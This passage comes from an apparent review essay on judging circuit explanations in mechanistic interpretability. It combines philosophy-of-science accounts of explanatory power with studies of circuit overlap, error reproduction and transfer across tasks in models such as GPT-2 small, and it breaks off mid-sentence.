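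To check that their tests could detect two mechanisms where two existed, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A word at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorized table. In six of these models, the researchers confirmed by direct ablation that copying relied on the attention heads and table lookup relied on the MLPs. The circuits ACDC found for the two rules overlapped by 21%, only slightly more than the 14% expected by chance for circuits of their sizes, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

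This makes the finding of one shared mechanism for the copying task more credible, but the evidence is limited to one family of models, this task and a smaller study of subject-verb agreement. The circuits don't distinguish between word positions, so two groups of words could use the same edge at different positions without the tests detecting it. The results also don't show how much of the variation comes from independent pathways in the model and how much from instability in the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

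### Counting every explanation

In very small networks, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, trained to compute XOR. It found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data.

Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. An interpretation divides each neuron's activations into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1, and it counts as valid if every neuron then behaves like a gate applied to the neurons before it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The ambiguity remained when they started from an algorithm instead. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them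 onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

The network has 18 connections, which gives 262,144 possible sets. Only 85 of these are working circuits, so a random set would almost never work, and most of the 85 would probably perform better than random subgraphs. That doesn't make any of them the explanation. The figure of 85 overstates the number of rival explanations, since a working circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as a second circuit.

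As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits.

Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account of how a network works. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all explanations that fit equally well, which in the two-node example means stating that either node is sufficient.

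Training a network on more tasks reduced the ambiguity somewhat. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the average number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer to form alternative circuits.

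## What philosophers of science mean by explanatory power

When several circuits of similar size reproduce a behavior equally well, we can't use fit or size to choose between them. Philosophers of science face the same problem with theories. Many think a good theory explains many things with few resources, but they disagree about which resources to count. A theory that seems to use few resources when we count one kind can be trivial when we count another.

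### Fewer independent facts

Friedman (1974) argues in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts we have to take as given. His main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From this we can derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman argues that if the theory did nothing else, it would only replace one brute fact with another. But the laws of mechanics also let us derive how fast gases diffuse, how much heat they absorb, how planets move and how objects fall, so someone who accepts those laws no longer has to accept each of these facts separately.

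It is hard to say what counts as one fact. We could join the Boyle–Charles law, Graham's law of diffusion, Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion with "and". The result entails all four but explains none of them. We can't tell how many facts a sentence states by counting its parts, because we can split any sentence S into parts. If P follows from S, then S is equivalent to the pair "P" and "if P, then S".

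Friedman's solution is to count a part only if we could have good grounds to accept it without having good enough grounds to accept the whole. Astronomers had evidence for Kepler's laws that didn't support any claim about gases, so the joined sentence contains at least four facts and doesn't reduce the number of facts. In the artificial split, by contrast, our only reason to believe "if P, then S" might be that we already believe S.

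This test would reject a union of unrelated circuits for the same reason it rejects the joined sentence. It would also be very strict. If each edge counts as one fact, W in the invented example replaces 10 behaviors with 1,024 facts, and even A replaces 4 behaviors with 20. If the facts to explain were prompts instead, A would replace 400 facts with 20, and W would reduce the total once there were more than 1,024 prompts. But Friedman had general regularities in mind, and behaviors are closer to those than prompts are. If we count behaviors, a list of edges will rarely pass this test by itself, though a short statement of what the edges do together might.

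### Fewer patterns of argument

Philip Kitcher objected that Friedman's definition doesn't handle many good explanations well, because they combine several laws that we accept on separate grounds. *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (Kitcher, 1989) keeps the idea of unification but counts patterns of argument instead of facts.

An argument pattern is a template with three parts:

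- Schematic sentences have blanks in them, such as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P".
- Filling instructions state what can go in each blank. Here, A must be the name of a gene variant and P the name of a trait.
- A classification states which sentences are premises and which ones follow from others.

"Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia" fits this schematic sentence, and so do similar statements about other inherited conditions. A set of patterns has more unifying power if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has stringent patterns, which tightly restrict the arguments that fit them. Kitcher doesn't specify how to weigh these factors and accepts that some comparisons may have no definite answer.

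Kitcher also rules out using a pattern selectively. Someone who accepts a derivation of the path of Mars can't reject a derivation of the same form for Venus. Similarly, a researcher who explains the Mary-and-John task by saying that heads copy a name can't reject that explanation for another task in which heads copy a name in the same way.

The whole network does surprisingly well by Kitcher's measure. All its outputs follow from one pattern: take the input, apply the first layer's weights and nonlinear function, and repeat for each later layer. The pattern is also stringent, because it leaves only the input blank. The network may contain millions of weights, but Kitcher counts patterns, not the information inside them. Friedman's account would count each weight that we have to accept independently of the others.

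### Patterns that explain nothing

An even emptier pattern is "α, therefore α", where α can be any statement that scientists accept. This pattern derives every accepted statement from itself. Kitcher calls such cases spurious unification, and the stringency requirement is the first defense against them. The pattern has little unifying power because it restricts almost nothing.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, explains why this defense isn't enough. Suppose we list all the conclusions a respectable pattern yields, then return to "α, therefore α" with the added instruction that α must come from this list. The new pattern yields the same conclusions as the respectable one and is at least as stringent, but each conclusion now "explains" itself.

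Kitcher had noticed this loophole in 1981 and added a rule that a unification is spurious if relaxing the filling instructions would let us derive any sentence at all from its pattern. Gijsbers argues that this rule is too strict and too lenient. It excludes ordinary logical reasoning, such as explaining that a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. Yet it allows "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", since this pattern can only yield sentences about things bigger than the moon.

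In interpretability, a lookup table of a network's outputs has complete coverage because it takes what it should explain as a premise. The same is true of the causal model that Pîslar and colleagues used as their trivial case, whose only variable is the answer.

Gijsbers finds a theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert more promising because it counts premises. In their scheme, an observation scores zero if we simply accept it and above zero if we can infer it from the rest of our knowledge. A basic hypothesis scores below zero, and a complex one scores lower than a simple one. Deriving an observation from itself doesn't raise the score, because we are still simply accepting it.

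Suppose we add 1 point for each behavior we can infer and subtract 3 for each basic mechanism (both figures are invented). One mechanism behind four behaviors scores 4 − 3 = 1, while four separate mechanisms, one for each behavior, score 4 − 12 = −8. Schurz and Lambert require the penalty for a new hypothesis to exceed the gain from one inferred observation, so inventing a hypothesis to explain a single observation never improves the total. They otherwise leave the values open. Their scheme would reject W only if the penalty for a complex hypothesis were large enough, and someone has to set that penalty, just as they have to choose λ in a circuit search.

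Even a theory that counts premises correctly may miss the direction of explanation. The laws of optics let us calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, or the length from the height, but only the height explains the shadow. Gijsbers argues that unification can't account for this asymmetry and concludes that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. Circuit research avoids this particular problem through interventions, since ablating a head can change the network's output, but editing the output afterwards doesn't change the head.

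### Short theories in an invented vocabulary

David Lewis proposed a similar balance to define which regularities are laws of nature. His best-system account, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), compares all true theories of the world by their simplicity and their strength, meaning how informative they are. A list of every fact would be as strong as possible but not at all simple, while "Everything is identical to itself" is simple but uninformative. The laws are the regularities that follow from the theory with the best balance of simplicity and strength.

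In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis described a problem with this account. We can take any theory, however long, and invent a predicate F that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false. "Everything is F" is then exactly as strong as the original theory but only three words long. To prevent this, Lewis required a theory's basic terms to stand for natural properties, such as mass and charge, which mark real similarities between things. We can compare the simplicity of theories only after translating them into such terms.

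The same trick works on a neural network. We could define "N-processing" as whatever the network does and then explain every output by saying that the network N-processes its input. Sutter and colleagues did something close to this when they used an eight-layer map to fit a one-variable algorithm to an untrained language model. Lewis's remedy would require us to write out the map in natural terms and count its length as part of the explanation's length. But researchers haven't agreed on a list of natural terms for neural networks. Neurons, attention heads and learned features are all candidates.

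Lewis did not specify how to weigh strength against simplicity. He thought that, if nature is kind, one theory will be so far ahead that any reasonable weighting will select it. No candidate in the invented example is that far ahead. A is best over a roughly eightfold range of penalties per edge, and B is best over the fourfold range just below it.

The best-system account penalizes a theory for its length when stated in natural terms, but it doesn't require the theory's parts to be related. If nature contained two unrelated sets of regularities, the best theory would state both.

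### Explanations glued together from unrelated causes

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens argues that we explain an event by starting with causes that were enough to produce it and then removing every detail that made no difference. If a brick breaks a window, the explanation leaves out the brick's color and replaces its exact weight with "heavy enough". Removing detail makes the explanation shorter and lets it cover more cases.

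Taken too far, this procedure would favor bad explanations. "Either something heavy hit the window or a loud note shattered it" assumes less than "something heavy hit the window", covers more cases, and still implies that the window broke. Strevens excludes this combined explanation by requiring cohesion, which means that all the ways an explanation could be true must involve similar causal processes. An impact and a resonating note are too different, so they belong in separate explanations.

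Cohesion penalizes variety, not size. A large circuit is cohesive if every part contributes to one process, but a small circuit that covers two tasks by unrelated routes is not. In the two-rule transformers of Bayat Makou and colleagues, for instance, a circuit with both the copying heads and the table-lookup MLPs could reproduce all the behavior, but by Strevens's standard it would be two explanations. W fails instead because, for most behaviors, it contains edges that make no difference, which Strevens would remove before considering cohesion.

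Whether two processes are similar depends on how finely we describe them. Every run of a network performs the same sequence of multiplications, additions and nonlinear functions, but two runs may have almost nothing in common if we describe them by which heads affect the answer. Anyone who applies cohesion to circuits therefore has to choose a level of description first, and a coarse enough description could make even a list of separate mechanisms look like one process.

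### Explanatory power as reduced surprise

The phrase "explanatory power" also has a narrower, technical meaning. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, found that philosophers use it in more than one way. Mackonis holds that it results from a combination of unification, depth and simplicity. Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger treat it as the degree to which an explanation makes a fact less surprising.

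Schupbach and Sprenger proposed a formula for this in 2011. If e is the fact to explain, h is the hypothesis that explains it, and ¬e means that e is false, then the power of h is

ℰ(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | ¬e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | ¬e)]

The result is 1 if h guarantees e, 0 if h makes no difference to it, and −1 if h rules it out.

Suppose e is the fact that a network answers "Mary" to a certain prompt. Someone who has heard no explanation gives this a probability of 20%, and would raise it to 90% on learning that h is true. If h itself started with a probability of 10%, Bayes' theorem gives

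P(h | e) = 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.2 = 0.45

P(h | ¬e) = 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.0125

The power of h is therefore 0.4375/0.4625, or about 0.95. Now suppose that h is much more complicated, and that its starting probability is only 0.1% for this reason. Both results become 100 times smaller, but their ratio doesn't change, so the power is still 0.95. We can see this directly by rewriting the formula:

ℰ(e, h) = [P(e | h)P(¬e) − P(¬e | h)P(e)] / [P(e | h)P(¬e) + P(¬e | h)P(e)]

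The starting probability of h has disappeared. In Bayesian reasoning, that probability is the usual place to penalize a complicated hypothesis, so the formula contains no such penalty. With P(e) fixed at 20%, only the probability that h gives to e matters:

| Probability of "Mary" given h | Power of h |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.65 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1 |

Schupbach and Sprenger designed their measure of explanatory power so that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis does not change its score. A circuit would therefore keep its score if someone added a hundred useless edges, and a complete copy of the network would score 1 on every prompt. The measure scores fit, as faithfulness and misfit do.

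### A list of virtues for interpretability

Gemes (1994) argued, against Friedman and Kitcher, that explanations have no common essence. There are several explanatory virtues, and an explanation can have more of one and less of another.

Zukerman's survey shows why it helps to distinguish such virtues. One theory is more complete than another if it explains more observations, regardless of how much theory it needs. It is more unifying if it explains more kinds of facts with the same amount of theoretical content. Coverage alone measures only completeness, and W is the most complete explanation possible.

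Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this approach to neural networks. Their framework combines virtues from four sources: Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, David Deutsch's idea of hard-to-vary explanations, and the view that good explanations appeal to general laws. Their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), defines which explanations count as mechanistic. Such explanations must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, describe a chain of causes, and make testable predictions. These conditions don't limit an explanation's size, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that without a demand for simplicity, the network could serve as its own causal model.

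They distinguish three kinds of simplicity:

- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation.
- Conciseness is the number of bits needed to describe it, given some background theory.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

These measures can rank explanations differently. The MLP that Yip and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so an explanation that mentions all of them isn't parsimonious, and a code that describes them one by one needs many bits. But a short program could generate an idealized version of them, because each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under the same curve. The third measure, the length of the shortest program, therefore comes closest to favoring explanations based on a common rule. It is also the hardest to use, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

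Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most critical of parsimony. It is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a very complicated entity is counted the same as a simple one. Lewis's invented predicate illustrates this weakness, since "everything is F" mentions only one property.

For unification, they use a formula from Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), who divide an explanation's fit into two parts. Descriptiveness is how well the explanation E predicts each data point separately. Co-explanation is whatever it adds by predicting them together:

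CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose E states that the same mechanism handles two prompts, but not whether the mechanism works. Each answer then has a 50% chance of being right, and the two are either both right or both wrong, so the chance that both are right is also 50%, compared with 25% if they were independent. When both turn out to be right, the co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.

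Co-explanation can fall when an explanation gets better. Suppose we learn that the mechanism always works, and add this to E. Each answer is now certain to be right, and so are both together, which makes the co-explanation log₂(1/1) = 0 bits. The total fit has improved from −1 bit to 0, but all of it now comes from descriptiveness.

The same thing happens with an ordinary circuit. Once we know the circuit, we have a probability for the output on each prompt, and learning the result for one prompt doesn't change the probability for the next. Its co-explanation is therefore zero, whether all behaviors share its parts or each behavior has its own. The formula gives higher scores to claims that link uncertain results, such as "whatever handles the first task also handles the second", but it doesn't measure how many parts a finished explanation reuses.

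Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess current methods using a rubric rather than calculated scores. Circuit research does well on accuracy and on making testable predictions, but poorly on unification, co-explanation and general laws. They point out that researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and pay less attention to how circuits relate or combine. When the circuits for two related tasks share components, this doesn't count in an explanation's favor under the usual methods. Compact proofs do better overall but get the same low mark for unification.

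They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. Their best example of something more unified is the induction head, a type of attention head that helps a model continue repeated sequences, because models seem to reuse such heads for many tasks.

They also regard the virtues as signs of truth, so they think a unified explanation is more likely to be correct than a patchwork that fits equally well. Zukerman follows the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in classifying coverage and simplicity as pragmatic virtues, which are reasons to use a theory whether or not it is true. If van Fraassen is right, unification makes an explanation of a network easier to use but gives no reason to think the network works as the explanation describes.

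### When a longer explanation is better

If simplicity is pragmatic, the best length should depend on who needs the explanation. Strevens plays down such concerns and compares the conventions of communication to the atmospheric distortion that an astronomer has to see past. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, take the opposite approach and measure an explanation by how much it improves the listener's decisions, allowing for the effort of producing and understanding it.

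In one of their examples, Bob comes home to find that someone has drunk his milk. He knows that the culprit is Charlie, Dana or both, and he wants to confront whoever did it. In fact, both did. Bob's reward depends on whom he confronts:

| Bob confronts | Only Charlie did it | Only Dana did it | Both did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Bob considers all three possibilities equally likely. If he hears "Charlie drank it" and takes this literally, he can't tell whether Dana drank some too. Confronting Charlie and confronting both have the same expected reward, so he might do either. Since both are guilty, his reward averages 0.5. If he hears "Charlie and Dana both drank it", he confronts both and gets 1. The longer explanation is better unless the extra effort outweighs this gain of 0.5.

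In another example, a house burned down because it had a thatched roof and there was a drought. A neighbor deciding whether to replace a thatched roof needs to know only that the roof was a cause. Mentioning the drought would make the explanation longer without changing the decision, so the shorter explanation is better here.

Harding and colleagues also doubt that length is a good measure of simplicity. "The short circuit caused the fire" and "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" may refer to the same event, but most listeners would find the second harder to understand, though someone who has never heard of short circuits might find it easier. Harding and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people often preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms.

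The backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit present a similar choice. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small normally finds the right name doesn't need to know about them, but someone who plans to disable the main heads does, so the larger circuit is the better explanation for that person. Because this account penalizes effort, W would be acceptable for a user who only needed accurate predictions and could run the network with little effort. Ranking explanations on this account requires specifying who will use them and for what.

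### Whether neural networks have unifying explanations

A network might also be too complicated for any explanation to unify its behavior. In *What Is Interpretability?* (2021), Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued that complexity doesn't make a neural network less explainable. They examined four accounts of explanation, two based on laws or statistical regularities and two on causes or mechanisms. Under all four, an explanation is still an explanation when it gets more complex. It may become harder to understand, but they treat that as a separate matter.

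The philosopher Yunus Prasetya replied in 2022 that they had left out unification. For a unificationist, complexity does matter, because an explanation with too many patterns or basic facts no longer unifies anything. Prasetya concluded that neural networks are not explainable on this account. Erasmus and Brunet defended their position later that year in *Interpretability and Unification*.

Prasetya seems right that the four accounts don't settle the question, but the negative conclusion depends on the version of unification. Friedman and Kitcher both judge a whole body of explanations. Deriving a single output from millions of weights means accepting millions of facts to explain one, but the same weights yield all of the network's outputs. The full calculation could then do well by Kitcher's count of patterns, but it would do well by a count of independent facts only if the network had more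 independent behaviors than weights. A simpler explanation that covers many behaviors approximately could still unify them, though whether one exists depends on the network.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that deep networks often capture real regularities in the subjects they model, but that their understanding is fractured. On this view, their competence tends to come from many pieces that each work in a limited range, rather than from a few principles that apply everywhere. The hypothesis is about how networks represent their subjects, not how people explain networks. But if it is correct, an accurate explanation of a network may have to be partly a list of these pieces, and a score that always rewards unification could favor an explanation that is more unified than the network itself.

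## Judging a claim that a mechanism is general

Suppose a paper reports that one circuit handles six tasks. The circuit could be a single mechanism that all six tasks use, or six unrelated mechanisms grouped under one name. Coverage and faithfulness can be identical in the two cases. The difference matters when predicting whether the circuit will handle a seventh task, because unrelated mechanisms give little reason to expect that it will.

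### Listing the behaviors first

Coverage depends on how someone divides up behaviors, so it can change even when the circuit and the network stay the same. In the invented example, candidate A covers 4 of 10 behaviors, or 40%. If a researcher splits one of those four into five, one for each sentence template, A covers 8 of 14, or 57%. Splitting a behavior that A doesn't cover into five would instead reduce its coverage to 4 of 14, or 29%.

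Inspecting the network doesn't produce a single correct list either. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked the model's edges by how much performance changes without them. Combinations with sufficiently similar rankings counted as one family. When the required correlation was 0.4, all 64 combinations formed one family. At 0.6 there were about five, including one for numbers of equal length and one for problems with a much longer first number. Close to 1, nearly every combination was a separate family. A circuit for addition could therefore count as covering one behavior, about five or nearly 64, depending on the threshold.

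Some of these divisions reflect real differences in what the model can do. For example, its accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20% when the longer number came second instead of first. A researcher may have good reasons to count the two orders as separate behaviors, but should decide before searching for circuits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should specify what they want to explain precisely enough to determine what kind of organization an explanation has to capture. This means writing down the behaviors, the prompts for each one, and how much faithfulness will count as coverage. If a coarse list and a fine list of behaviors are both reasonable, the researcher can report coverage for both.

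### Including the network's mistakes

Most lists contain only tasks the network performs well, and a circuit gets a high score for producing the right answers. But a network's mistakes are also part of its behavior, so a circuit that corrects them explains the network inaccurately.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* measured how often circuits agreed with the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model was wrong, a circuit had to give the same wrong answer to count as agreeing. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the study tested the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues and circuits found by three automated searches, replacing ablated activations with averages. The circuits reproduced 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors.

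The 26-head circuit reproduced 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. An overall score can't show this gap, because the model was wrong on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The circuit matched the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, and its faithfulness was 0.956.

Errors may be harder to reproduce because they tend to be close calls, in which a small disturbance can change the answer. The study therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. On some multiple-choice science questions, the gap mostly disappeared or even reversed. One circuit reproduced 80% of all correct answers and 55% of the errors, but only 47% of the close correct answers. On the Mary-and-John task, a gap remained for every circuit tested. In a task about documenting Python functions, though, one automated search found a circuit that reproduced errors about as often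 as correct answers (69% and 66%).

Adding 63 nodes to the 26-head circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on 26,000 new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Each node is an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. Random additions with the same structure reproduced only 17–41% of the errors. Some of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. With "gave a bone to", for example, the added heads pass on information about the bone that affects which name the model chooses. Replacing this information with what the heads would have read from "snack" returned the circuit to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors.

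Whether those 63 nodes are worth including depends on the list of behaviors. Adding them lets the circuit reproduce 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000. If the score is an average over all prompts, almost any size penalty will outweigh that gain. If errors are listed separately, the larger circuit covers far more of them.

### Counting shared edges

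Once the list is fixed, a researcher can search for a circuit for each behavior separately and measure how much the circuits share. If C₁ to Cₙ are the separate circuits, the number of edges saved by sharing is

saving = |C₁| + … + |Cₙ| − |C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ|

The last term is the size of the union, which counts each edge once. The saving is largest when the biggest circuit contains all the others.

| Candidate | Sum of the separate circuits | Union | Saving | Largest possible saving | Saving expected by chance |
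|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 15 = 60 | 20 | 40 | 45 | 1.3 |
| B | 6 × 20 = 120 | 120 | 0 | 100 | 5.7 |

The last column assumes that each circuit is a uniformly random set of edges from the 1,024 in the network. A saves 40 edges, which is close to the maximum and far more than chance would produce. B saves none, so it is six separate mechanisms described as one. But with 1,000 prompts and a penalty of 1 nat per edge, B has the better score (550 against 640), because its better fit outweighs the edges that A saves.

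The separate circuits have to be as small as the required faithfulness allows. Otherwise, someone could offer the whole network as the circuit for each of the 10 behaviors and report a saving of 10,240 − 1,024 = 9,216 edges. Adding the same 100 useless edges to each of B's six circuits would also raise its saving, from 0 to 500.

### When shared edges mislead

A low saving can be misleading when a network has several ways to perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance. The saving is 96 out of a combined 2,447 edges, which would suggest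 two mechanisms for a single behavior.

A necessity test would not have revealed the alternative circuit, because removing either one left the rest of the model at about 46% accuracy, roughly chance for a choice between two names. But Chen and colleagues looked for circuits with little overlap, so their result doesn't show how often an ordinary search will find such different ones. Choosing correctly between two names is also an easier standard to meet than matching the model's probabilities.

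Two checks can help before concluding that a low saving means separate mechanisms. The first is to repeat the search for a single behavior and measure how much the resulting circuits overlap. If they share only a quarter of their edges, a similar overlap between two behaviors is no evidence that the behaviors use different mechanisms. The second is to search again with a reward for reusing edges, the reverse of the penalty that Chen and colleagues used. If this makes B's six circuits much smaller in total without making them less faithful, the search caused the original saving of zero.

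A high saving can also mislead, because many tasks depend on the same general-purpose parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five language models, using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as components. The tasks included addition, the Mary-and-John task and science questions. On average, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points.

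In one model, Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani point out that earlier researchers treated overlap between circuits as a sign of a shared algorithm, for example when the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. Overlap between the circuits for addition and science questions is harder to explain that way.

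A researcher can reduce this problem by finding circuits for a few unrelated control tasks and leaving out any edge that appears in their circuits. Suppose all four of A's circuits contain the same 10 edges, and the control circuits contain them too. Without those edges, A's circuits have 5 edges each, or 20 in total, and their union has 10. The saving falls from 40 edges to 10. That is still half of the remaining total, so there would still be some support for the claim that A is general.

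Another option is to use smaller components, but this may hide real sharing between tasks. When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons, circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. However, circuits for different examples of the same task also had little in common. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for whole components.

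The same edge may carry different information in different tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe evidence that the same Name Mover Head can carry different signals under different sentence templates while keeping its general role. Cohesion in Strevens's sense requires the tasks to share a process, and counting shared edges can't determine whether they do.

### Testing transfer

A more direct test of sharing is to find a circuit on one behavior and run it on another, which can give a different result from counting shared edges. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and five tested abilities such as reasoning and factual knowledge. Circuits for the language-form tasks had little overlap even with each other, but they performed other language-form tasks better than they performed the reasoning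 and knowledge tasks. The edge counts may therefore have missed shared mechanisms.

An early transfer study shows how such a test can go wrong. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the 26-head Mary-and-John circuit on altered prompts. The circuit's supposed algorithm is to rule out any repeated name and output the one that remains. That algorithm should fail when both names occur twice, as they do when a sentence such as "Mary was happy" comes just before John hands over the drink. Another variant mentioned Mary three times.

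| Prompt | Logit difference, model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit kept working, and outperformed the model by a wide margin. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit lets the heads that detect repeated names receive information from the second "John", but it has no such path for the second "Mary", so ablating everything outside the circuit removes the information that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit then always suppresses "John", which happens to give the right answer, but the full model doesn't solve the task this way.

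Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits used every head in the original circuit and added paths from other words, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85% with the original. They concluded that the original circuit generalizes surprisingly well. The reuse of heads supports that conclusion, but the original circuit's high scores on the altered prompts don't, because the model's own scores fell on those prompts.

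*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested transfer on a larger scale, with four tasks and three models. One task was entity binding, in which the prompt states which box each of several objects is in, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. The others were the Mary-and-John task, addition, and completing a repeated sequence. The study used 32 variants of these tasks, which differed in complexity, syntax or the kind of items in them. For example, a variant might have three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. The circuit found for each variant was then run on related variants. Transfer counted as failed if the circuit was less faithful on a related variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

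| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit found on one variant also worked on the other in 172 of 272 cases, or 63%, counting each direction separately. Most pairs transferred in only one direction. In one model, a circuit found on additions of three numbers also worked for two numbers, but a circuit found on two numbers did not work for three. In such cases, one circuit may contain the other's mechanism along with something extra, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. Reporting only the successful direction would make the mechanism look more general than it is.

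The totals mainly reflect entity binding, which supplied three quarters of the pairs. Many of those pairs differed only in which item the prompt asked about. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Edge overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the total number of distinct edges in the pair, was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

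The criterion for transfer counted only a shortfall in faithfulness as a failure. A circuit that overshoots, as the Mary-and-John circuit did on altered prompts, would therefore pass even though it doesn't match the network.

The transfer test also has to use a circuit found on one behavior alone, because searching on all the behaviors at once can produce a faithful circuit that combines different mechanisms. This is the problem with B, and the same study has a real case of it. The study searched for a single circuit on an equal mix of addition and entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so it seemed to cover both. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only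 in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither.

A single behavior on the list may also involve more than one mechanism. The study's proposed remedy is to group the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. In all seven pairs with no transfer, the grouping mostly separated the two variants without using their labels. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

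When a circuit seems to transfer perfectly, the number of prompts limits how strong the conclusion can be. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable difference between copying common words and copying rare ones. They calculated that, depending on the model, they had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

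### Removing the circuit and checking other tasks

Transfer tests run a circuit by itself. Ablating the circuit from the intact network provides different evidence, namely which behaviors depend on it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this with two scores, called kill and net. They replace the circuit's activations with those from a contrasting prompt. If Y is the average logit difference on a task, then

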